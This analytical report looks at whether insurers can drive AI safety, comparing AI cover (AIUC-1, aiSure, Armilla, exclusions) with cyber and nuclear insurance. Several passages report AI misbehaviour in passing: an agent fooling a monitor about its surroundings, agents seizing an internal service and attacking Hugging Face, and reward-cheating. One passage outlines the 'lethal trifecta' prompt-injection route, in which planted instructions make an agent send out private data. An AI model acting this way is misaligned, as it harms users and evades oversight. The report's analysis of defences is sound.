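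Overall, the data support Schwarcz and Wolff's view that insurers demanded controls before they had good evidence for them and had trouble checking how well customers used them. They don't support the stronger claim that cyber insurance did little to improve security. Testing that claim would require comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones, but Marsh McLennan's studies only compare companies with and without particular controls.

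"Nearly impossible" also seems too strong, because some cyber insurers already give discounts for excellent security. But they have not shown that those discounts match the losses the controls prevent. Neither Trout's loss ratios nor his argument that crude premiums restrain activity provides that evidence.

### What is different about AI?

Configuration is likely to matter as much for AI as for cybersecurity, as Anthropic's switched-off weapons classifiers showed. Both fields also depend on a few suppliers. Many companies use the same cloud services, and many AI products use the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. A model developer's safeguard might therefore prevent more losses than anything individual customers do, but a deployer's policy gives the insurer no direct power over the developer.

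Some AI losses should be easier to study than cyberattacks. An AI agent that orders the wrong supplies or quotes the wrong price has no opponent who changes tactics after every failure. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this, but they expect AI to change too fast for insurers to benefit, except in narrow uses where companies have long relied on it. Realistic staged tests could also make up for some of the missing claims data.

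Outside scanning will help insurers less with AI developers. A scan of a company's public systems can find an unprotected login page, but it can't show whether the company's training tasks reward cheating or whether staff respond to alarms during a test. To check those things, the insurer would need access to the developer's internal records, which is much more intrusive than the inspections that cyber customers resisted.

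AI losses are also spread across general liability, cyber and professional liability policies, and Schwarcz and Wolff worry that no single group of underwriters will see enough of them to become expert. That could change as insurers exclude AI from their ordinary policies, because separate AI policies would bring the claims together. By April 2026, according to CSIS, American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Participants in the 2012 workshop said insurers used exclusions in a similar way, to push companies towards separate cyber policies. However, a company without a separate AI policy would have no cover for the excluded losses.

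When cyber insurers faced a surge in ransomware claims, security professionals had already been recommending most of the 12 controls for years, and companies could buy many of them ready-made. AI insurers can borrow some of these controls, such as limits on who can log in and what an agent can access, but they have no comparable list of measures for making the model itself behave well.

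## What do AI insurers require today, and on what evidence?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, wrote its own list of safeguards because there was no agreed list to borrow. AIUC launched in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would offer a safety standard called AIUC-1, audits of AI agents against that standard, and insurance for the harm those agents cause. Munich Re insures AI models without such a standard, and pays out if a model's measured performance falls too low. Other insurers have excluded AI losses from their policies.

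### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent as a company has set it up, not to the underlying model. In July 2026 it had 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC reproduced them in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

| Area | Number of requirements | Example | What the text leaves open |
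|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data according to its task | How much access the task needs |
| Security | 10 | Restrict the agent to approved services | Which services to approve |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful answers every three months | What counts as a pass |
| Reliability | 4 | Cap the agent's transactions | The size of the cap |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for errors that cost customers money | Most of what the plan contains |
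| Society | 2 | Have guardrails against use for weapons of mass destruction | How well they must work |

AIUC's rule on "tool calls", the actions an agent takes through other software, is among the most concrete. The company should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each action before it runs, and limit how often the agent can act. For an agent that pays invoices, a low cap on payments would limit the loss from a fraud whichever model the agent runs on. But the wording would allow a cap of $1 million as well as one of $1,000, although an auditor might object to the higher one. AIUC also treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplement, so a company could probably get a certificate without anyone approving the agent's larger payments.

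Other requirements depend on a test. Every three months, outside experts have to check how often the agent "hallucinates", or states something false as if it were true. The requirement sets no maximum rate. In AIUC's view, the company that uses the agent should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is sensible for a standard that has to suit many kinds of agent, but it means an underwriter needs to see the test results as well as the certificate.

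AIUC-1 is weakest on the dangers that come from the model itself. Under AIUC-1, a company should show that its agent won't help somebody build a biological weapon mainly by supplying the model developer's own test results. A small software firm can hardly run such tests itself, but an auditor who accepts the developer's results learns nothing new about the model and may not learn whether the developer has switched its safeguards on.

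### How AIUC tests agents

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check a company's policies and controls. BSI, for example, offers this service through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months, covering deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks that the company has defined for itself, hallucinations and unauthorised actions. This is much more frequent than the yearly questionnaire that many insurers use. But if a company changes the agent's model the day after a test, the new version might go almost three months without another outside test, although the company has to approve the change and test the new version itself. AIUC's filing recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever its model, instructions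 or permissions change, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

AIUC also recommends judging an agent by a record of its actions, including the tools it used, the permissions it had and the results. It considers the model's written reasoning an unverified explanation. That seems wise after the Mythos 5 incident, in which a monitor accepted the model's mistaken claim that its surroundings were simulated.

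The standard changes often. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that AIUC reviews it every quarter, and that the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents (controls are the more detailed measures under each requirement). The April revision updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. The electrical code, by contrast, had a new edition about every two years. Quick revisions help AIUC respond to new attacks, but two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different rules. Anyone who later compares the losses of certified and uncertified agents will have to account for these changes.

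AIUC says it ties the price and availability of insurance to the audit results, with better terms for safer systems, according to Reinsurance News. Rune Kvist of AIUC compared this to car insurance and airbags in his interview with Fortune. Both statements describe a discount, but neither gives its size or the test result that earns it. Even with crash tests and millions of claims to learn from, car insurers gave a discount for anti-lock brakes that their own claims records later did not support.

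### The first policy

On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that it was the first company with active insurance based on AIUC-1. Businesses use its voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), traditional insurers back the policy, which covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks.

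The certificate involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. How much 5,000 tests can show depends on how varied they are. Suppose they covered ten kinds of failure, with 500 independent tests of each, and the agent passed them all. By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, its failure rate for each kind could still be as high as

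3 ÷ 500 = 0.6 per cent

ElevenLabs says its customers have deployed more than three million agents. If each agent faced one attack of a given kind in a year, a failure rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 18,000 successful attacks. The true rate could be far lower, and most successful attacks might cost little. But 5,000 tests are few compared with three million agents, and a flaw in the software they share could affect many agents at once.

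AIUC's filing contains no figures on claims or losses, so it provides no evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses than others. Good evidence is unlikely to exist yet. The ElevenLabs policy is less than a year old, and even if certification halved the risk, detecting the difference could take thousands of policy-years. Companies that volunteer for an audit are also likely to be more careful than average, which makes it harder to tell whether certification itself reduces losses.

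For now, the case for AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's tests and on reasoning about how the standard's requirements would prevent harm. That reasoning is stronger for limits on what an agent can do or access than for filters meant to detect harmful or false answers.

### Writing the standard and selling the insurance

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It compares this to the credit rating business, in which bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. An agency that gives harsh ratings may lose customers to a more generous one. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC names Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, as a model for its standard.

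AIUC's founders reply that they would lose commission if the agents they insured caused heavy losses, as Mindgard explains. This gives AIUC a better reason to test honestly than a rating agency has, since a rating agency doesn't usually insure the bonds it rates. Underwriters' Laboratories had a similar safeguard because fire insurers backed it.

But AIUC doesn't carry most of the risk itself. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the "managing general agents", firms that write policies on behalf of other insurers, who pay the claims. If claims were high, those insurers could cut AIUC's commission or stop working with it, but that might take years, whereas AIUC benefits from each new customer immediately. The insurers therefore have good reason to check some of the test results themselves.

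An insurer that writes a standard will naturally concentrate on the losses it covers. Fifteen of AIUC-1's 51 requirements concern accountability, such as keeping logs and planning for failures, and two concern the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. That balance may suit an AI customer service agent, but an AIUC-1 certificate is not a judgement about how dangerous the underlying model is.

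AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that a certificate should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also warns that relying on a few testers or methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If one company's tests miss a flaw, they may miss it in every agent that company certifies. Insurers could then face many claims at once from customers they had considered safe.

### Insuring a measured result

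Munich Re avoids some of these problems by insuring something narrower. Its product aiSure, on sale since 2018, mainly covers "model drift", in which a model that isn't updated gradually loses accuracy as the world changes. Leung and colleagues explain that an AI vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re covers the vendor's liability under that guarantee.

For example, a vendor might sell a model that reads the total from scanned invoices and guarantee that it will read at least 98 per cent of them correctly. The vendor would pay the customer $100,000 for any quarter in which the model fell short, and the insurer would reimburse the vendor.

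Before setting a price, the insurer tests the model on 2,000 invoices that are new to it, and people check the answers. The model gets 1,970 right, or 98.5 per cent. Its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 98 to 99 per cent, because the result depends partly on which invoices happened to be chosen.

At the end of each quarter, an independent firm will check another 2,000 invoices chosen at random from the customer's real work. The insurer calculates how often the model would fall short by chance.

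| True accuracy | Chance of missing a 98% guarantee | Chance of missing a 97.5% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 98.0% | 46% | 5% |

If the insurer thinks the two accuracies are equally likely, the expected loss per quarter for the 98 per cent guarantee is

(0.03 + 0.46) ÷ 2 × $100,000 = $24,500

A guarantee of 97.5 per cent would bring this down to about $2,500. The insurer might therefore ask the vendor to promise slightly less or pay for a larger test. It would also add a margin for drift, since next quarter's invoices may be harder to read than those in the test.

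If the model gets fewer than 1,960 of the quarter's 2,000 invoices right, the vendor pays the customer and the insurer reimburses the vendor. Nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless or find out why the model failed.

The guarantee acts as a performance rule for this one product, so the insurer doesn't need a safety code or have to know which safety measures work. If the vendor improves the model by any method, the improvement shows up in the next test, and the insurer can lower the price.

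This works because an invoice has one correct total and the model reads thousands of invoices under similar conditions. Many AI tasks aren't like that. Two honest experts are much more likely to disagree about whether a chatbot's legal advice was wrong than about an invoice total. Insurance Thought Leadership compares AI tests to weather insurance, which can pay out when an official weather station records a certain figure. A hallucination rate is less dependable than a weather reading because it changes with the test questions, who judges the answers, the version of the model and the business using it.

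Average accuracy can also hide serious errors. The check counts a misread $10 invoice and a misread $1 million invoice equally, so a model could meet the guarantee while losing the customer a large sum. A vendor could give a separate guarantee for large invoices. But no quarterly sample would be large enough to measure the risk of a rare disaster, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon.

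### Liability cover without a guarantee

Companies can buy broader cover for AI errors. Armilla launched an AI liability policy in April 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer (Armilla, 2025). The policy covers third-party losses from hallucinations or drift, as well as an agent's wrong decisions, unintended leaks and property damage. It also covers some costs of investigations under AI laws. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Armilla evaluates the customer's AI, so it can at least try to tell a good system from a bad one.

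Many technology companies instead buy ordinary professional liability insurance with an AI clause added. Insurers price this cover on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without assessing the AI. This is close to what Schwarcz and Wolff predicted. The same article calls the total premium from dedicated AI liability policies "immaterial", so the insurers that test AI have little influence on the market so far.

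Gallagher Re's warning about unsuitable evaluations suggests that testing isn't conclusive evidence either. A company that sells both the test and the policy has an extra reason to let outsiders check whether the test results predict claims.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Verisk writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. On January 1, 2026, it introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. If a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer false information about allergens and the customer fell ill, an insurer that had added the exclusion might refuse to pay.

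Some insurers have filed their own, broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley filed one in late 2025 for several kinds of professional and management liability, and a separate one for the use, deployment or development of AI. Leung and colleagues also list filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others, although their full wording isn't always public.

Insurers of architects and engineers have excluded AI-generated drawings, specifications and code from cover. They cite Stanford figures on how often legal and general-purpose AI tools hallucinate, which range from 20 to 33 per cent in one set and from 58 to 88 per cent in another. These figures are a reason for caution, but they don't measure how often an engineer would miss a mistake in an AI's drawing, which an insurer would need to know to set a price.

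AI exclusions don't reward good safeguards, because an engineer who checks every drawing made with AI loses the same cover as one who checks none. Either might stop using AI, buy a separate policy or take the risk.

### Which AI risks can a company insure?

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the insurer claimed to cover the threat, excluded it or left coverage unclear.

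They found a public position for only 461 combinations. Of these positions, 53 per cent were claims of cover, 28 per cent were unclear and 20 per cent were exclusions. Hallucination was among the most widely covered threats, with eight products claiming to cover it. AIUC claimed to cover 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re's aiSure 12. Berkley's exclusion for professional and management liability removed cover for 39 of the threats.

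Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's website named it, even though the policy itself might contain exceptions. They therefore call their figures an upper limit. The 55 threats also overlap, so the 44 counted for AIUC are not 44 separate kinds of loss.

Insurance that covers a threat by name can still leave a large loss uncovered. In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake video call to imitate an executive of the engineering firm Arup and got the company to send them $25 million. The cyber insurer Coalition now offers cover for the cost of responding to a deepfake, but whether a company could recover the stolen money would still depend on the wording of its crime insurance.

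Leung and colleagues consider hallucination insurable partly because several insurers quote a price for it. That is weak evidence, because an insurer can quote a price without having measured the risk. Cyber insurers quoted prices for years while giving little weight to their customers' security.

The discussion of the "lethal trifecta" is more useful. The programmer Simon Willison uses this term for an agent that can access private data, read content from strangers and send messages out. An instruction planted in that content can make the agent send out the private data. Filters catch about 95 per cent of known attack patterns, which isn't enough against an attacker who can keep trying. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this route completely.

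An insurer could turn this into a design rule, and an inspector could check it from the agent's permissions. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covered or excluded the trifecta, and current products don't appear to price it directly. They suggest that insurers consider an agent's design when choosing customers and setting conditions, before trying to price the risk. AIUC-1 restricts parts of the combination but does not prohibit it. A complete ban could rule out useful agents, such as one that answers customers' emails, which may need all three abilities. Requiring a design such as CaMeL, which limits where information can go, may be more practical.

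### How much cover is available, and for whom?

The published limits are large enough for many business losses but small compared with a catastrophe.

| Product | What it mainly covers | Published limit | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm from an agent's failures | $50 million | Companies that sell or use agents |
| Armilla | Errors, leaks and agent failures | $25 million | Companies that deploy AI |
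| Testudo | AI liability | $8.5 million at launch | American companies |
| Munich Re aiSure | Failure to meet a performance guarantee | Aimed at medium-sized customers | AI vendors |

The Testudo figure comes from Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. AgentInsured (2026) reports that new backers raised Testudo's limit to $9.25 million in March. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion of damage, which is 20 times AIUC's limit.

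None of the 14 dedicated AI products that Leung and colleagues list is described as cover for frontier developers. The list includes policies for small businesses, technology start-ups, cloud customers and self-driving vehicles. A frontier developer may have private cover, and could presumably get an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent it sells. But that certificate would not apply to the training runs and internal tests in which the worst incidents of 2026 began.

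Insurers of deployers are still exposed to the developers' mistakes. Suppose an insurer has 500 customers, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $5 million a year and, if the losses are independent, will almost never pay more than $15 million. If all 500 use the same model and only a fault in that model can cause the loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other.

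Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but can't readily price a supplier's mistake that affects many customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses from such a failure. For now, an insurer can protect itself by limiting how many of its customers depend on the same model.

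## Could insurers help to create the missing code?

Boiler insurers sold cover for almost half a century before the United States had a national boiler code, and fire insurers helped to pay for the laboratory that tested electrical fittings. Some people therefore argue that AI insurers don't need a code before they start selling cover, because they can fund the research that produces one.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, trace this idea back to 1752, when Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) in Philadelphia. They also credit car insurers, who set up a crash-testing institute in 1959, with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. That figure is weak evidence of insurers' influence, since more than half the century had passed before the institute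 opened.

The economic argument is better. Safety research is expensive for the company that does it but cheap for competitors to copy, so Trout expects AI companies to do too little of it. Suppose a $20 million project would save each of five developers $6 million in losses. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $30 million in claims.

Supporters of this idea rely heavily on nuclear power, where insurers took on a dangerous new technology with almost no claims to learn from.

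### What nuclear insurers had to work with

In the spring of 1956, American insurers formed pools to share the liability risk from reactors, according to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from about 1959. One pool had 141 members, so a single accident would have cost most of them little. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which settled who would pay for an accident and promised government money for losses above the insurers' limit. Trout describes the pool as the insurers' side of that bargain, and as a precedent for forcing insurers to cover AI. But the pools formed a year before the Act, though their members may have expected it.

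The modern pool, American Nuclear Insurers, inspects each site and gives it an "engineering rating", which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and with a safety index from the industry's own review body. So different inspectors seem to notice similar faults. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether plants with better ratings have fewer of them.

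Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the plants' operators, covers damage at the site itself. Under NRC (1997), an operator needs $1.06 billion of this cover or the most that private insurers generally offer, whichever is less. A plant therefore doesn't have to close just because the market can't supply enough insurance.

The review body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Operators have a financial interest in the safety of one another's plants, because they must all contribute if an accident costs more than the private insurance covers. If they split an excess of $5 billion equally across 100 reactors, they would owe $50 million per reactor. Reddy, writing in a newsletter, thinks this shared liability is partly why operators set up the institute. They had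 also just seen one company's accident turn the public against the whole industry.

None of these bodies had to discover from scratch what makes a reactor dangerous. Engineers knew that the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and melts if it loses its cooling, and they could calculate how much heat it produces. They also had four decades of experience with the boiler code when the first insurance pools opened. The federal government had run its own reactors since the 1940s, and every private reactor needed a federal license. Insurers added a second inspection to this system. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so an inspector's findings can hold for years.

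Trout says that serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90 per cent, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Insurers may well deserve some credit, but regulators and the industry's reviewers were working on the plants at the same time, and nobody has separated the effects of the three groups.

### Did insurers judge the risk better than the government?

Trout's most striking evidence is that nuclear insurers put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at one in 400 per year of operation, which proved more accurate than the official estimate of one in 20,000. The evidence favours the insurers, but less clearly than it seems from the two numbers.

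The first number is not a forecast that insurers made. Trout takes it from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a report on how to pay for dismantling old reactors, which inferred it from the premiums that insurers charged. The basic calculation is

implied chance = part of the premium that covers losses ÷ payout after an accident

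Suppose an insurer charges $250,000 a year for $100 million of cover, and any accident would use up the full amount. If the whole premium covers expected losses, the implied chance of an accident that year is one in 400. If $150,000 of it pays for inspections, expenses and a margin for uncertainty, the implied chance is one in 1,000. An insurer can charge a high premium because it expects many accidents or because it doesn't know how many to expect.

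The official figure comes from NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, which the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored. Its analysts estimated how often individual parts would fail and combined the results. In an invented example, a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start one time in 200:

1/100 × 1/200 = 1/20,000

Now suppose that a fifth of the pump failures happen in floods, which disable the backup as well. The chance of losing both pumps rises to at least

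1/100 × 1/5 = 1/500

Analysts who overlook the flood will think the plant is about 40 times safer than it is. GAO, the US government's audit office, later supported the NRC's use of this method but warned that it left many unknowns, including floods. GAO advised the NRC not to make such estimates the main basis for its decisions.

A rough check against history is possible. American power reactors had operated for very roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island.

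| Assumed chance of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 500 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

One accident makes the official figure look much too low, but it can't show that the insurers' figure of one in 400 was right, since one in 2,000 would also be plausible. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At a rate of one in 400, there should have been about ten meltdowns. The insurers' figure is therefore much too high for the later period, though plants had also become safer.

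Trout also cites the NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) in the insurers' favour. The study estimated the chance that each real mishap could have led to core damage, then added up the chances for each year. If the chances across 70 reactors added up to 0.07 in one year, the average risk would be 0.001 per reactor, or one in 1,000. This is a clever way to learn from near misses, but each of those chances is itself an estimate, so Trout is checking one estimate against another rather than against a count of meltdowns.

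The insurers were probably closer to the truth in the 1970s, perhaps because they charged extra for what they didn't know. They are therefore useful as a sceptical second opinion, but a high premium doesn't show an engineer which part to replace.

An AI insurer could study near misses, as the NRC does, such as OpenAI's agents taking over an internal service a few days before they attacked Hugging Face. Somebody would have to estimate how likely each one was to become a disaster, without anything like the models reactor engineers use. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests starting with a simpler exercise, in which insurers would price the worst AI risks as the federal government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would make insurers think about disasters they might otherwise overlook, although they would still be guessing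 which safeguards help.

### Making developers buy catastrophe cover

Trout's 2025 proposal would legally require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against certain catastrophes. Each would need roughly $2 billion or more of cover. The insurer could not exclude harm from weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement with a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it is not independent enough to restrain the parent.

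Nobody sells this much cover today. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. The head of the AI insurer Testudo says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million.

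Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers if they don't. The pool would probably charge more. At an annual rate of 6 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million a year. Five developers would together pay $600 million a year, and a single full claim would use up more than three years of those premiums. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such rare, enormous losses. He thinks the main benefit is that somebody with a lot of money at stake would study the risks full-time and insist on safeguards.

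The government would name the disasters, and the insurer would write the safety rules. Because the insurer would have hardly any past claims to draw on, it would have to justify those rules by modelling how accidents happen and by testing members' systems. Nuclear insurers did much the same, but they understood reactors much better than AI insurers would understand AI systems.

A more serious problem is that insurers may pay for lawyers instead of safety, as some cyber insurers have. Trout accepts this too, and in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) he proposed changing the law so that developers pay for certain disasters, up to a limit, whether or not they were careless. A developer would then gain little by hiding evidence of carelessness. He points to American workplaces, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after new laws had made employers responsible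 for injuries. Insurers' safety engineers probably helped, though the laws date from the 1910s and machinery was improving anyway.

Lawyers could still argue over who caused a harm. If a terrorist consulted three companies' models and a textbook, each developer could deny that its model made the difference. Trout concedes that insurance works poorly when nobody can trace the cause of the harm.

### A mutual that sets standards

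The latest version of the idea is *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Rajiv Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist. They consider the courts too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI risk, and complain that most cases end in a settlement instead of an expert investigation. They propose a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards and have its members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

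The developers would own the mutual and pay for it, and the mutual would decide which standards to enforce. It could produce better evidence than any member could alone. For example, it could test five developers' models with and without a new monitor, and require the monitor only if using it caught more escape attempts on most of the models.

All three work for AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist co-founded. AIUC could gain customers if developers had to be insured. Kvist also used to work for Anthropic, a likely member of the mutual. Trout says AIUC did not fund the research for his 2025 proposal.

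The people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that the mutual would have to restrain. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. This risk seems real, though companies list every risk they can think of in such filings. Trout replies that a government regulator would have the same trouble finding experts, and that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do.

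That arrangement suits nuclear power better than AI. Electricity companies mostly served separate areas when they set up their review body, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would see Anthropic's secrets, and would later return to an employer that might have to pay for any stricter rule. Trout notes that no single member would control the mutual's board, but the board could still adopt a lenient rule if every member wanted it.

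Smaller companies might instead object that the rules would be too strict for them. The Straits Times reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Trout says that American law would stop the mutual from arbitrarily excluding anyone. It could presumably still turn away a developer that broke a clear safety rule. But if insurance were compulsory and nobody else sold it, refusing cover would shut the developer down. A mutual might hesitate to do that to one of its owners, whereas boiler insurers could refuse a bad boiler much more easily.

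The mutual's first rules would also have to come largely from what its members already do. The boiler code began that way, but the trade's habits were based on decades of experience. A rule that developers must monitor their models' written reasoning, for example, could outlast its usefulness. Trout wants insurers' monitoring and pricing to adapt as fast as the technology. To keep its rules current, the mutual could let each one expire after a year unless new tests still supported it.

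Developers might watch one another even without a law that requires insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier companies share liability for one another's disasters, which could lead them to form a mutual insurer voluntarily. Each company's share would be large because there are so few of them. If one of five developers left $5 billion of damages unpaid, the other four would owe $1.25 billion each, compared with $50 million per reactor for the same sum in the nuclear example. That would give developers a strong reason to monitor their competitors, but they could do so only if those competitors gave them access.

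### Collecting the evidence first

Greg Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS gives more of the early work to government. He uses a standard list of nine criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI fails three of them: insurers don't know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will happen, and they can't see what their customers are doing. He recommends four steps:

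1. The standards agency NIST should build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems.
2. State insurance regulators should work with the federal government on AI exclusions before the current wording becomes standard.
3. Congress should prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses, like the one for nuclear power, and introduce it in stages.
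4. Governments should license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety, and speed up work on standards they can check against.

Allen says the database is the cheapest step and that the other three depend on it. It would help insurers see which failures are common. But to find out whether a safeguard works, they would also need to know how many companies use it without incidents. Audits by the licensed organisations could supply some of that information.

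The fourth step has a weakness that insurance might fix. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that under the leading proposals, verifiers would compete to certify developers, who would pay them. It objects that a verifier loses no money of its own if it is too lenient, whereas an insurer has to pay for the harm. Supporters of licensing reply that the government would hold the verifiers to account. That might work, but the government would have to notice the leniency before an accident revealed it.

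Allen also answers the broader objection that insurers are not accountable to voters and don't have to consider anything beyond their own losses. He replies that legislation often fails or arrives too late, and that cyber insurers in practice set the rules for corporate security while Congress debated. But he also writes that the cyber market never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them.

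| Proposal | Who would write the rules? | Who would pay? | How would anyone show that a rule works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's compulsory cover | The new insurer, for disasters the government names | Developers, through premiums | Models of accidents, inspections and tests |
| Dattani's mutual | The mutual | Its members | Reviews of incidents and shared research |
| Allen's plan for CSIS | Standards bodies, with licensed organisations checking compliance | Taxpayers for the database, probably developers for the checks | Incident records and audits |

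### Do public rules have to come first?

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators act now than wait for insurers. Trout is more hopeful about insurers, but he also wants transparency laws and clearer liability, and the mandate he proposes would need an act of Congress or something like it. Allen's plan starts with a federal database. They therefore agree more about the need for government than the debate suggests.

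Trout acknowledges the danger that governments may never build the expertise to write their own rules if private ones seem to be working. But he argues that private rules can also prepare the way for public ones, as when car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

The historical examples support both views. Federal licensing of reactors came before most nuclear insurance, which supports Schwarcz and Wolff. Boiler and fire insurers wrote their own rules before most states had any, which supports Trout. But the boiler insurers started from publicly funded research, and the fire insurers could draw on physics.

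Legislators can require incident reports before they know which safeguards work. A mutual could then pay for experiments on the most common failures and publish the results so that outsiders could check them. The nuclear industry, by contrast, usually keeps its safety index private.
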